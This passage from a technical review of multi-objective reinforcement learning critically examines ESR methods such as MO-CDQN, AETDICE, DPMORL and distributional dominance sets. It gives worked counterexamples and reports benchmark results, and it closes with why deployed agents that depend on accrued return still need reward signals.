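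The workshop paper *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) presents a small test of this. The agent chooses between a path that always gives (3,3) and a path that gives (10,0) or (0,10) with equal probability. The utility is the product of the two totals.

| Path | Utility in each episode | Average return | Utility of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | (3,3) | 9 |
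| Random | 0 | (5,5) | 25 |

A learner that stores average vectors picks the random path and scores zero every time. In the experiment, Welfare Q-Learning failed, while EUPG, MOCAC and the paper's own algorithm solved the problem. (The text of the paper gives slightly different rewards from its diagram, but the conclusion is the same for both.)

Interference can also arise in a deterministic environment. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two reward totals, and an agent that has collected nothing so far makes the last choice of an episode between (4,0) and (0,4). Both options have a utility of zero. If the learner breaks the tie at random, the average return it stores for the previous step is (2,2), which wrongly suggests a utility of 2. Vamplew and colleagues found that breaking ties consistently reduces the problem but does not remove it.

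In the test by Chouaki and colleagues, a Q-learner that gets the utility as its reward needs to store only one number for each path, 9 for the safe one and 0 for the random one. Their conclusion that a value-based method for ESR has to represent the entire distribution of returns therefore does not follow from the test.

### MO-CDQN

MO-CDQN, the algorithm from the workshop paper, keeps the distribution of returns. It extends C51, a well-known single-reward method that predicts how likely each possible return is. The conference paper *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

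For each objective, the designer sets a minimum and a maximum in advance and spaces values evenly between them. Every combination of these values is a point on a grid. For each action in state s, a neural network outputs a probability for every grid point x, where x is a possible value of the vector return from that moment on. With 21 values per objective, three objectives need 9,261 probabilities per action, and six would need about 86 million. Adding the accrued return to a learner's state requires only one more input per objective.

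**The shift and the choice.** To choose an action, the agent moves the whole grid by its accrued return, applies u to every shifted point and averages:

Q(a) = Σ P(x|s,a) u(z + γᵗx)

It then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). As published, this rule depends on the scale of u. In one test, final scores are around 0.1, and two actions worth 0.1 and 0 would have probabilities of 52% and 48%. A policy this close to uniformly random would be unlikely to score well, so the code presumably scales the values or otherwise reduces the randomness.

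To update its network, the agent replays random samples of its stored experience. For a recorded move from s to s′ by action a with reward r, it finds the action in s′ that currently looks best, takes the predicted distribution for that action, scales it by γ and shifts it by r. The resulting points usually fall between grid points, so the algorithm divides their probability among the nearby ones. It then trains the network to predict this distribution for s and a. A slowly changing copy of the network supplies the targets, which keeps the learning stable.

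Dividing probability among neighbouring grid values preserves the average but adds spread, which can change the expected value of a nonlinear utility. In Fishwood, the paper's grid has 11 values from 0 to 20 fish, so a certain catch of one fish is stored as an even chance of zero or two. If the cook has wood for exactly one fish, the certain catch has a utility of 1, while the stored version has an expected utility of ½.

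### MO-CDQN's results

The first experiments compare MO-CDQN with EUPG and MOCAC on six simulated tasks, each with one utility function. The baselines got twice as many steps as MO-CDQN.

| Task | Utility | MO-CDQN steps | Baseline steps | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree | Product of three totals | 500,000 | 1 million | 11 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Repaying a debt on time | 100,000 | 200,000 | 11 |
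| Fishwood | Number of grilled fish | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 |
| Four-Room | Product of three totals | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 |
| Minecart | Product of two totals | 2.5 million | 5 million | 5 |
| MountainCar | Penalty for time and effort | 2.5 million | 5 million | 5 |

Chouaki and colleagues report that MO-CDQN learned better policies on all six. In Fishwood it needed fewer than 100,000 steps to reach a level that took MOCAC more than 200,000. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, its policy needed fewer than 110 moves and the baselines' policies more than 160. A likely reason is that MO-CDQN, unlike the baselines, can reuse old experience many times.

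The second set has five utility functions per task and adds another baseline, which runs PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on the augmented process. Each method had 100,000 steps per utility function. The set also includes a version of MO-CDQN that trains five learners at once on shared experience, one per utility function. At each step, every learner proposes an action, the algorithm carries out one at random, and all five train on the outcome. This version had 500,000 steps in total.

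The table gives the median over five seeds of the best score each method reached.

| Task and utility | MO-CDQN | MOCAC | EUPG | PPO, augmented | MO-CDQN, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree, larger total | 8.55 | 8.05 | 8.06 | 8.94 | 8.52 |
| Fruit Tree, smaller total | 4.11 | 2.04 | 3.07 | 2.99 | 4.81 |
| Fruit Tree, product | 24.78 | 10.64 | 23.98 | 24.80 | 36.04 |
| Four-Room, product | 10.12 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 24.64 |
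| Four-Room, closeness to (4,4,4) | −1.24 | −3.63 | −4.72 | −2.46 | −0.40 |

The shared version had the best score on nine of the ten utility functions. Choosing one learner to control each whole episode, instead of drawing a new proposal at every step, gave similar results. The single-utility version clearly beat PPO on all five Four-Room utilities, but PPO was slightly ahead on three of the five Fruit Tree utilities. Chouaki and colleagues' claim that the single-utility version matches or beats every baseline is therefore nearly, but not entirely, right.

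The comparison between the shared and single versions is not quite fair, because each learner in the shared version trains on all 500,000 steps, five times as many as a single learner had. When the workshop paper gave the single version 500,000 steps for each utility function in Fruit Tree, the two versions had the same score on the product (36.04, as in the table) and were close on the other four. Sharing therefore mainly saves data in Fruit Tree, since it needs 500,000 steps to learn five policies about as good as those that otherwise take 2.5 million.

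Extra data probably doesn't fully explain the gain in Four-Room. The single learner's published curve for the product covers 500,000 steps and does not rise much above 10, while the shared version reached 24.64. The other learners may have led it to parts of the map it would not have explored alone. The results vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.46 for the shared version.

PPO's weak scores in Four-Room are only weak evidence against the augmented process itself. PPO, like EUPG, learns only from fresh episodes, so the comparison confounds how the methods handle utility with how often they reuse data. A Q-learner that reuses stored experience and runs on the augmented state, with the utility as its reward, would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

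### Does MO-CDQN find the best policy?

Chouaki and colleagues also state a theorem about K-Lipschitz utility functions, which never change by more than K times the summed change in the totals. According to the theorem, if γK is below 1, each update multiplies the largest error in expected utility by at most γK. They conclude in a corollary that the learned distributions then have the highest possible expected utility.

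Most of the paper's tasks do not meet this condition. In Four-Room, each total can reach 4, so one more unit of an objective can raise the product by 16. K is therefore 16, and γ would have to be below 1/16. The Fishwood utility jumps with every second piece of wood, so no K exists. Among the six single-utility tasks, only Fruit Tree meets the condition, because the experimenters scaled each of its objectives to lie between 0 and 1.

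The theorem is false. If it were true, a designer could meet its condition by dividing the utility by a large number, which lowers K and leaves the best policies unchanged, but a change of units should not make a learner converge faster. Suppose there is a single ordinary reward and u(G) = G/2, so K is ½. If one estimate puts every future return at 0 and another puts it at 2, their utilities differ by 1. After an update, the returns differ by 2γ and the utilities by γ, but the theorem allows the utilities to differ by at most γ/2.

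The theorem fails more seriously in the nonlinear case. Let u be the smaller of two totals, for which K is 1. One estimate puts every future return at (4,0), and the other puts it at (0,4). Both have utility 0, so by the theorem their utilities must still be equal after an update. But if the next reward is (4,0), the first estimate gives a utility of 0 and the second gives nearly 4. The utility of the future alone does not determine the utility of past and future together, which is also why the ordinary Bellman equation fails.

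The corollary fails because the update ignores the accrued return when choosing the next action. The agent takes this return into account when it acts, but the update picks the action in s′ with the highest average of u(r + γx), where r is only the latest reward. The pseudocode in the workshop paper stores the accrued return and the time step with every sample but does not use them here. They are not inputs to the network either, so it has only one distribution for each state and action, whatever the agent has collected. The conference paper defines its update in the same way.

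In Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem this does no harm. The final choice is between (4,0) and (0,4), the network predicts both correctly, and the shift by the accrued return shows which one balances the totals. But it does do harm if we make two small changes to the problem. The first is to give the agent a choice at the start, either to take (3,3) and stop or to enter the two-step problem. The second is to add an empty step between the random first reward and the final choice.

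1. Entering is best, because an agent that remembers the first reward can always finish with (4,4), for a utility of 4.
2. In the update for the empty step, the latest reward is zero, so (4,0) and (0,4) both score 0. The algorithm breaks the tie without regard to the first reward.
3. The stored distribution for entering therefore has balanced totals only half the time, and its expected utility is 2.
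4. The agent takes (3,3) and scores 3.

With γ = 0.99, the numbers change slightly but the choice stays the same. The example meets the theorem's condition because K is 1. If the agent did enter, it would make the right final choice, but its predictions do not account for this.

The remedy is to give the network z and t as inputs and to choose the next action that maximizes the average of u(z + γᵗr + γᵗ⁺¹x). The learner then uses the augmented state, so for a single utility function it could predict only the expected utility and drop the grid.

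The flaw does not affect the Fruit Tree results, because all reward there comes at the end of the episode, so the accrued return is zero at every decision. It may well matter in Four-Room, where the agent collects three kinds of item. Once the agent has every item of one kind, its future total for that kind is zero, so the product of the future totals is zero for every plan. The update then provides almost no basis for choosing between plans, even though the true utility still depends on how many of the other items the agent collects.

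### Learning from recorded episodes

In some settings, such as medicine, an agent can't experiment and has to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. *AETDICE* presents the first methods for ESR in this offline setting. They start by adding up the rewards in each episode and attaching the accrued return, the time step and the utility-difference reward to every move.

After that, an existing offline algorithm can do the learning. The paper uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the values of actions in the data without estimating values for actions that never occur there. The result, which the paper calls ESR-IQL, is the simplest form of the construction.

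The paper's own algorithm, also called AETDICE, works with frequencies. It asks how much more or less often the best policy would make each recorded move than the data does. A network ν estimates the value of each augmented state, and the algorithm calculates

e = reward + ν(next state) − ν(current state)

which is positive for moves that turn out better than expected. The weight of a move is 1 + e/β, or zero if that is negative, where β controls how closely the new policy must stay to the data. Finally, the algorithm trains a policy to imitate the recorded moves according to their weights. For objectives with a nonlinear outer function, it also learns how much each average utility should count.

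One test is a maze in which a moving point earns reward for being near each of two or three goals. An episode lasts 300 steps, and the ESR utility is a sum of logarithms, so the agent has to visit all the goals. The table gives ESR scores averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Two goals | Three goals |
|---|---|---|
| AETDICE, trained for ESR | 6.67 | 6.79 |
| ESR-IQL | 6.56 | 7.20 |
| AETDICE, trained for SER | 4.06 | −0.19 |
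| Best weighted sum | 3.67 | −0.26 |

With three goals, the standard learner on the augmented state did best. It scored 7.46 higher than the weighted sum and, because the scores are logarithmic, its totals were typically about 12 times as high per goal.

The taxi task with two groups of passengers gave a similar result. Policies that AETDICE trained for ESR scored 1.20 on ESR, while those it trained for SER scored 0.11. On SER, the ESR-trained policies scored 1.13 and the SER-trained policies scored 1.80.

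The simulated robots are a weaker test of the augmented state. In one set of runs the utility was exponential, which makes a learner with all its weight on a single objective hard to beat, and such a learner doesn't need its accrued return as an input. On expert recordings of the four-legged robot, ESR-IQL scored 1,251 and the best weighted sum scored 1,221. On lower-quality recordings of the two-legged walker, with equal weight on the two exponential utilities, the weighted sum scored 8,120 and ESR-IQL scored 6,711.

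The methods differed more clearly on the ratio of distance to energy. On a simulated running robot, with both exponents at one half, plain imitation of the recordings scored 3.7, ESR-IQL scored 22.0, and AETDICE's frequency method, trained for ESR, scored 45.8. So neither ESR method beats the other in every experiment.

Offline learning on the augmented state also requires data that cover each relevant combination of state, action, time step and accrued return. The paper describes this requirement as fundamentally more demanding than that of ordinary offline learning, which needs coverage of only the states and actions. A hospital may have many records of a treatment at a certain stage of an illness, but few from patients who had already had severe side effects. The experiments avoid much of this difficulty. For the taxi, the researchers generated the data by switching between policies during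 each episode, which produced a wide variety of accrued returns, but ordinary recordings may be much less varied.

### What small benchmarks can measure

In Fruit Tree, an agent makes seven left-or-right choices per episode to reach one of 128 leaves. It could try every leaf once in 896 steps and would then know the best one for any utility function. The methods in the comparison had 100,000 steps per utility function, yet those trained on a single utility function still scored far below the best known product. Their scores therefore reflect how well they explore and train neural networks more than how well they make multi-objective decisions.

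A task can test whether a learner uses its accrued return well only if random events leave one objective behind while the agent still has time to respond. Fishwood and LadderWorld meet both conditions, but Fishwood has only two locations and LadderWorld only two tracks. Good scores on them show that a method can work, but not how well it would work with a large state, many objectives or rewards that are hard to measure. Most of the comparisons also use between three and 16 runs.

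One advantage of small problems is that a planner can calculate the best possible score. For Fishwood this takes a short backward recursion. The result tables for MO-CDQN and AETDICE omit this score, so readers can see which learner did best but not how far each fell short of the optimum.

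## Learning return distributions when the utility function is unknown

The reduction to a scalar reward requires knowing the utility function before training starts, and each new utility function gives the agent a new problem. The alternative is to find in advance every policy that some user might want. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach in three phases. An algorithm computes a set of policies, the user picks one once their preferences are known, and the agent carries it out.

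The difficulty is deciding which policies to keep when u is unknown.

### Why average returns are not enough

Under SER, the usual answer is the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other policy's average return is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one.

Under ESR, policies with the same average return vector can have different expected utilities. Suppose one policy always returns (4,4), while another returns (8,0) or (0,8) with equal probability, so both average (4,4). If the utility is the smaller of the two returns, the first policy scores 4 and the second scores 0. If the utility is x² + y², the first scores 32 and the second 64. Each policy is therefore better for some users, even though their averages are identical.

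Averages can also remove a policy that some users need. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which a traveller needs one of five vaccines, each rated from 0 to 5 for safety and for effectiveness. The ratings vary from person to person. These are three of the five:

| Vaccine | Possible ratings (safety, effectiveness) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0) 5%, (2,1) 5%, (3,2) 10%, (4,2) 80% | (3.7, 1.85) |
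| 3 | (1,0) 10%, (1,3) 10%, (3,4) 20%, (5,4) 60% | (3.8, 3.5) |
| 4 | (1,0) 10%, (2,1) 40%, (3,1) 40%, (3,2) 10% | (2.4, 1.0) |

Vaccine 3 has the best average on both objectives, so it is the only vaccine on the Pareto front. But it has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's rating never falls below 2. A traveller who mainly wants to avoid severe side effects should take vaccine 1, but a method that compares only averages would never offer it.

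### Comparing whole distributions

Some policies can still be discarded. Under the form of stochastic dominance that Cai and colleagues use, one return distribution dominates another if the two differ and every non-decreasing utility function rates the first at least as high as the second. A user whose utility never falls when the total return on any objective rises therefore loses nothing if the policy with the dominated distribution is discarded.

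An equivalent condition avoids having to check every utility function. The first distribution dominates the second if their outcomes can be paired, in equal shares of probability, so that the first distribution's outcome in each pair is at least as good in every objective. For example, vaccine 1 dominates vaccine 4. We can pair the 10% of cases in which vaccine 4 gives (1,0) with the 10% in which vaccine 1 gives (2,0) or (2,1). In the remaining 90%, vaccine 4 gives at most (3,2) and vaccine 1 gives at least (3,2). Neither vaccine 1 nor vaccine 3 dominates the other, so both stay.

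Cai and colleagues call a policy distributionally Pareto-optimal if no other policy's return distribution dominates its return distribution. With finitely many policies, the set of all such policies contains a best one for every non-decreasing utility function. The set also contains the whole Pareto front. For a single objective, they prove that the set includes a policy with the best conditional value at risk. Finding such a policy otherwise requires searching over many utility functions.

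### A quicker test that leaves some users out

Hayes and colleagues use a quicker test in practice. For a return vector v, let F(v) be the probability that a policy ends with at most v₁ in the first objective and at most v₂ in the second. One policy beats another if its F is nowhere higher and somewhere lower, so it is never more likely to fall short in both objectives at once. The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy beats. In the vaccine example, it contains vaccines 1 and 3.

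This test is equivalent to stochastic dominance when there is a single objective, but with two or more it is weaker and can remove a policy that some users prefer. Suppose policy A ends at (5,0) or (0,5) and policy B ends at (4,4) or (0,0), with each policy's two outcomes equally likely.

- A never has less than 5 in both objectives at once, whereas B ends at (0,0) half the time. A's F is nowhere higher than B's, so A passes the test and B drops out.
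- If the utility is the smaller total, A scores 0 and B scores 2. If it is the product, A scores 0 and B scores 8.

Hayes and colleagues present a second test, based on the probability of exceeding v, as interchangeable with the first. But the second test gives a different result here. B has a 50% chance of exceeding (1,1) and A has none, so neither policy eliminates the other.

The proof behind the first test assumes that the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ is never positive, which means that having more of one objective never makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. Economists call such users multivariate risk-averse. Offered either a coin flip between (good, bad) and (bad, good) or one between (good, good) and (bad, bad), they never prefer the second, which includes the worst outcome. A sum of logarithms or square roots meets the condition, as does a threshold on only one objective.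 The minimum, the product and the geometric mean do not, and neither does the utility of the cook who needs both fish and wood. These utilities reward balance within an episode and are the main reason for studying ESR. Hayes and colleagues state the condition in their theorem, but elsewhere they describe the ESR set as covering every increasing utility function.

Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, are clearer about this limit and give their own counterexample. They also propose a stricter rule, under which a policy distributionally dominates another if its F is nowhere higher and it is strictly better on at least one objective taken by itself. The policies that no other policy dominates in this way form the distributional undominated set. The stricter rule keeps some policies that would otherwise be discarded, but it still discards B.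 A's total in each objective is 5 or 0 with equal probability, and B's is 4 or 0, so A is strictly better on both.

The convex version of the set also removes any policy that a random mixture of other policies dominates. For example, one policy might end at (1,5), another at (5,1), and a third at either (1,3) or (3,1) with equal probability. Neither of the first two dominates the third alone, but an even mix of them does. For any utility function, at least one of the first two is as good as the third, so no user under ESR needs the third.

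| Set | A policy drops out if | Contains a best policy for |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | another has a better average vector | users under SER |
| ESR set | another passes the test on F | multivariate risk-averse users under ESR |
| Distributional undominated set | another passes the test and is strictly better on a single objective | the same users, and users under SER |
| Convex undominated set | a mixture of others does so | multivariate risk-averse users under ESR |
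| Distributionally Pareto-optimal policies | another is at least as good for every non-decreasing utility | all users with non-decreasing utility, under ESR or SER |

For a given collection of policies, the ESR set is a subset of the distributional undominated set, which is a subset of the set of distributionally Pareto-optimal policies. This follows from the definitions, since excluding a policy from a larger set requires stronger grounds. The convex set and the Pareto front overlap, but neither has to contain the other.

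Users outside the guarantee for risk-averse users may still benefit from the undominated set, but the guarantee does not ensure it. Röpke and colleagues tested two utilities that their theorem does not cover on one randomly generated problem. On the product of the totals, the best policy on the Pareto front scored 34.87 and the best in the undominated set scored 49.59. On the smaller total, the scores were 5.37 and 6.49. An exact test is feasible when distributions have finitely many outcomes, because finding the pairing is a standard network-flow problem, though it takes more work than comparing values of F.

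### Planning with sets of distributions

In a problem with many steps, a planner cannot list all policies and then compare them. Hayes, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, extend value iteration so that each state stores a set of return distributions instead of a single value. The update for a state has four steps:

1. For each action, pick one stored distribution from each possible next state.
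2. Multiply these distributions by the discount factor, shift each by the reward for the move, and mix them according to the transition probabilities.
3. Repeat for every combination of picks and every action.
4. Remove the distributions that others dominate.

The planner can safely remove dominated distributions at every state without using z, the return the agent will have accrued on the way there. If one distribution dominates another, it still does after both are shifted by the same z, scaled by the same discount factor, or substituted into the same mixture. Because the planner does not use z, however, it must keep many distributions in each state.

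The method was tested on Space Traders, a benchmark with nine policies. The ESR set contained one policy that was not on the Pareto front.

Röpke and colleagues use the same idea in a learning algorithm, DIMOQ, which estimates transition probabilities from random walks and records the rewards it observes. They tested it on five random two-objective problems of each size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
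|---|---|---|---|
| States, actions, steps | 5, 2, 3 | 10, 3, 5 | 15, 4, 7 |
| Average running time | 1 minute 21 seconds | 1 hour 49 minutes | 17 hours |
| Undominated set, average size | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Share also in the convex set | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| Share on the Pareto front | 40% | 6% | 3% |

One run on the large problem took almost 28 hours, even though that problem is still tiny. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. With 20 distributions in each of two next states, a single action produces 400 mixtures. DIMOQ limits this growth by rounding and by merging similar distributions, so the sets it returns are approximate. A set of several hundred policies is also too large for a person to read, although a computer can rank the policies in moments once the user supplies a utility function.

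### Whether the sets include policies with memory

Röpke and colleagues define a policy as a rule that depends only on the environment state, so the undominated set can exclude the best policy for a user under ESR. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem, the policy that always ends at (4,4) also depends on the first reward, so the set excludes it, and the best ESR in the set is 2 instead of 4.

The algorithms pick a continuation separately for each next state, so a plan can depend on the route in ways the definition does not allow. Suppose the two possible first rewards took the agent through two different states before it reached the middle state. The planner could then combine (0,4) after one state with (4,0) after the other, and its set would include the policy that always ends at (4,4). To carry out this plan, the agent would have to remember which state it had passed through. In the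 original problem, both rewards lead straight to the same state, so DIMOQ attaches the same continuation to both and still misses the best policy.

Putting the accrued return into the state solves this but multiplies the number of states, each of which needs its own set of distributions.

### DPMORL: many utility functions, one policy each

Cai and colleagues' DPMORL generates varied utility functions, solves the augmented problem for each with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and keeps the resulting policies instead of sets of distributions. Each policy takes the accrued return and the time step as inputs, so the collection can include policies that a set of state-only policies would miss.

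The utility functions are small neural networks. A network's output can never fall when an input rises if all its weights are zero or positive and each unit's response is non-decreasing. DPMORL enforces this by setting any negative weight to zero after every training update. To make the functions differ, it compares each network with the others at random points between 0 and 1 in every objective. The score of a network is its distance from its nearest neighbour, partly in values and partly in slopes, and training spreads the networks out. (The paper speaks of minimising this score, but variety requires maximising it.)

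DPMORL then adds a small term to each function, 0.01 times the average of the scaled totals. This makes the function strictly increasing, so any improvement in any objective raises the utility. Without the extra term, a learner could return a dominated policy. For example, if the utility is 1 for any total of at least 5 and 0 otherwise, a policy that always ends at 5 ties with one that always ends at 8.

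Theorem 1 of the paper states that a policy with the highest expected utility under a strictly increasing function is distributionally Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated it, we could pair their outcomes so that the dominating policy's outcome was never worse and, since the distributions differ, was strictly better in some pairs. Because the utility function is strictly increasing, the dominating policy would then have higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy had the highest.

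So every policy in the collection belongs there if the learner finds the optimum, but the theorem does not imply that the collection is complete. Even if utility functions only classify returns as acceptable or unacceptable, and any return better than an acceptable one is also acceptable, there are 184,756 such functions for two objectives with ten possible values each, whereas DPMORL trains on 20 functions.

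A user whose utility function is close to one of the 20 utility functions loses little expected utility, because if two functions never differ by more than ε, the best policy for one is within 2ε of optimal for the other. This guarantee doesn't extend to a user whose preferences are unlike all 20. The shared-experience version of MO-CDQN also trains for several utility functions and has the same limitation, but it leaves the choice of functions to the designer.

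The utility functions take inputs between 0 and 1, so DPMORL rescales returns using the lowest and highest totals seen so far. This can change the optimal policies when the utility is nonlinear, although Cai and colleagues state that it does not. For example, a function that rises steeply at the halfway point sets a target of 50 when the totals range from 0 to 100, but a target of 100 once the agent has discovered totals of 200. The rescaled utility is still increasing, so the theorem applies, but the designer does not know in advance which utility the agent will end up with.

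### DPMORL's results

The main experiments use five environments: MountainCar, Deep Sea Treasure, Fruit Tree, and two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, that balance movement against energy use. DPMORL and each baseline trained 20 policies for 10 million steps per policy, and DPMORL used PPO as its learning algorithm. The table compares DPMORL with the best baseline on two measures, both of which are better when higher.

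| Environment | Expected utility, DPMORL | Expected utility, best rival | Constraints, DPMORL | Constraints, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,493 | 2,374 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,190 | 413 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| MountainCar | −29.9 | −37.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 6.70 | 5.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Fruit Tree | 6.89 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

DPMORL came second on expected utility in Fruit Tree. In Deep Sea Treasure, it scored 8.68 on hypervolume, compared with 10.28 for another method. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of average returns a set of policies covers. DPMORL was also slightly behind in both environments on a measure that rewards high averages and low variation.

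These results are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. "Expected utility" here means the best policy's score on a random weighted sum of the objectives, averaged over many sets of weights. That score depends only on average returns, so it does not test whether DPMORL finds good policies for users with nonlinear preferences. The competing methods were designed for linear preferences, and DPMORL could hardly outscore one that had found the best policies for enough different weights. DPMORL's lead in Hopper therefore probably comes from how well PPO learns to control the robot, and has little to do with return distributions.

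The constraint measure is closer to the purpose. It uses 100 random sets of requirements, each specifying thresholds that certain weighted sums of the totals must reach. For each set, it records the highest probability with which any policy in the collection meets the requirements. The probability of meeting a set is an expected utility with a nonlinear u. However, Cai and colleagues drew the thresholds from the range of returns that DPMORL's policies had produced. In an environment where the competing methods earned lower returns overall, they would be unable to reach many thresholds for that reason alone.

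Increasing the number of policies from 5 to 20 raised expected utility only slightly in Hopper, from 3,274 to 3,378, but more than doubled it in HalfCheetah, from 818 to 1,749. The main results also use 20 policies but report 1,190 for HalfCheetah, so scores may vary a good deal between runs. The tables include no measure of spread.

A separate test on a map with several goals is more relevant to nonlinear utility. Each goal gives a random pair of rewards from its own distribution, and the learner found the goal with the highest expected utility for each utility function. But the agent receives the reward on arrival, so it has little use for its accrued return along the way. A more informative experiment would be to draw new nonlinear utilities after training, pick the best of the 20 policies for each, and compare it with a policy trained from scratch for that utility, to measure how much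 the gaps in the collection matter.

### Estimating the distributions

To choose a policy from a finished collection, the user or a program needs each policy's return distribution. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, Hayes (2022) points out that seeing whole distributions lets people avoid a policy with an unacceptable chance of a bad outcome, which they would not see from averages alone.

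If a simulator is available, the simplest approach is to run each policy many times and record the return vectors. For a utility between 0 and 1, about 4,600 episodes are enough to estimate a policy's expected utility to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, however many objectives there are. The same recordings can be reused for later users with other utilities.

Learning algorithms need more than this to predict distributions from every state or update them after each step. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) gives the first practical algorithms that provably converge for distributions of vector returns. Its results apply to a fixed policy with discounted rewards, in problems small enough to store the estimates in a table.

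Learning starts from a Bellman equation for distributions, in which the return from a state has the same distribution as the reward there plus γ times the return from a random next state. Applying this rule repeatedly brings any initial guess closer to the true distributions, but the number of possible returns to store can grow exponentially, so an algorithm has to compress the distributions after every update. Wiltzer and colleagues analyse two ways to do this.

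One way to learn a return distribution is to fix a set of points in advance and learn a probability for each, as MO-CDQN does. With m evenly spaced points and d objectives, the bound on the error, measured by a common distance between distributions, shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−1/(2d)). Halving the bound takes about 4 times as many points for one objective, 16 for two, 64 for three and 1,024 for five.

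The other way is to store a fixed number of equally likely points, called particles, whose positions can change. If the algorithm knows the transition probabilities, it can draw random next states and returns to form the new particles. The error bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles regardless of the number of objectives. This bound holds with high probability, but it does not cover the usual method of learning particles from experience, which moves them gradually and can get stuck.

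With a fixed set of points, Wiltzer and colleagues prove that learning from experience converges if some of the "probabilities" can be negative, as long as they all add up to 1 (for example, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1). The change is needed because the learner averages many noisy updates and compresses each one. With one objective, compressing before averaging gives the same result as compressing afterward, but with two or more the results can differ, and the standard proof fails. Allowing negative values makes the two results agree again, and the learner converges with probability 1. Converting the result back into ordinary probabilities at the end adds a limited error.

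In simulations on 100 random problems with two objectives, fixed points became much more accurate as their number grew. Particles did well when there were few of them but hardly improved with more, probably because they had settled into poor arrangements. With three objectives, fixed points could still be more accurate than particles, but far more of them were needed.

A small error in the distribution can still cause a large error in a threshold utility, as with RAVI's grid. The theory also takes the policy as given and does not show how to find a good one. If the policy depends on the accrued return, the learner's table must include that return too.

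## Why the trained agent still needs its rewards after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a fixed policy in an unchanging environment only has to observe the state, so its owner can switch the reward signal off. Vamplew and Foale point out that this is not possible when the policy also depends on the accrued return z. The agent needs z at every step, so someone has to keep measuring the rewards for as long as the agent is in use, even though it has stopped learning. They say earlier work on augmented states overlooked this.

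Whether a trained agent still needs its rewards depends more on its utility function than on its number of objectives, although the requirement has been presented as a difference between multi-objective and single-objective learning. The mining company's agent has only one reward, but it must still keep track of output because the company faces a penalty for missing its contracts. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of ten objectives can do without rewards once it has learned.

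### Where rewards are hard to get

In a video game or simulator, the agent works in the environment where it learned, so the code that computes the rewards is still there. Vamplew and Foale also count online financial trading as an easy case because it is mostly digital.

Computing rewards after deployment is harder for robots. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids by sight, but computing the rewards took extra equipment, such as thermal cameras, motion capture sensors and accelerometers. An ordinary policy needs this equipment only during training, but a policy that depends on accrued return also needs it after deployment, which may make the application impractical. A similar problem arises when such a policy is moved from simulation to hardware, because a simulator can compute rewards from internal variables that the real robot's sensors don't measure.

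Reward sensors can also fail. The agent then can't follow its learned policy, even if it can still observe the environment. In the two-step problem, a sensor stuck at zero would leave the agent in the middle state with an accrued return of (0,0), which never occurs there in training. A person who provides the rewards may also leave, as the supervisor does in an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The task stays the same, but the agent no longer observes how well it is doing.

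Even in digital settings, rewards can arrive too late. *LDACP* (2024) describes advertising on the video platform Kuaishou, where a program adjusts each campaign's bids about every ten minutes. Results are measured in conversions, the actions an advertiser pays for. In three of the four campaign types listed, the median conversion comes 20 minutes or more after the viewer sees the advertisement, and in live-stream campaigns a tenth of conversions take more than three days. The running count is therefore too low, and a program that relied on it would bid too cautiously.

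### Replacing the rewards with a model

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model that predicts the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state. This is easier than most reward modelling, which infers rewards from demonstrations or human preferences, because the true rewards are available during training and the designer can use ordinary supervised learning. The model still needs enough examples. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that an earlier method, which stored its reward estimates in a table, is limited by the need to observe the reward for every state and action.

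If the state, action and next state determine the reward, an accurate model reproduces it, and the agent can use the model's predictions without loss. If rewards are random, the model predicts only their average. Vamplew and Foale's second example shows the consequences. The agent first chooses between a safe route that always ends at (3,3) and the two-step problem, where it has to balance a random first reward of (4,0) or (0,4). The utility is again the smaller of the two totals.

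| Rewards the policy saw in training | Rewards it sees in use | What it does | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Enters and balances the totals | 4 |
| True | Model's average | Enters and guesses | 2 |
| Model's average | Model's average | Takes the safe route | 3 |

In the second row, the model predicts (2,2) for the random step, so the agent always reaches the middle state with an accrued return of (2,2). This input never occurred in training, so the agent's choice there is unpredictable. Neither action is better, because without the true reward each is wrong half the time. The agent's mistake was to enter, which made sense only when it could see its rewards. It loses two units of utility, one unavoidably because it no longer has the rewards and one because it didn't plan for their absence.

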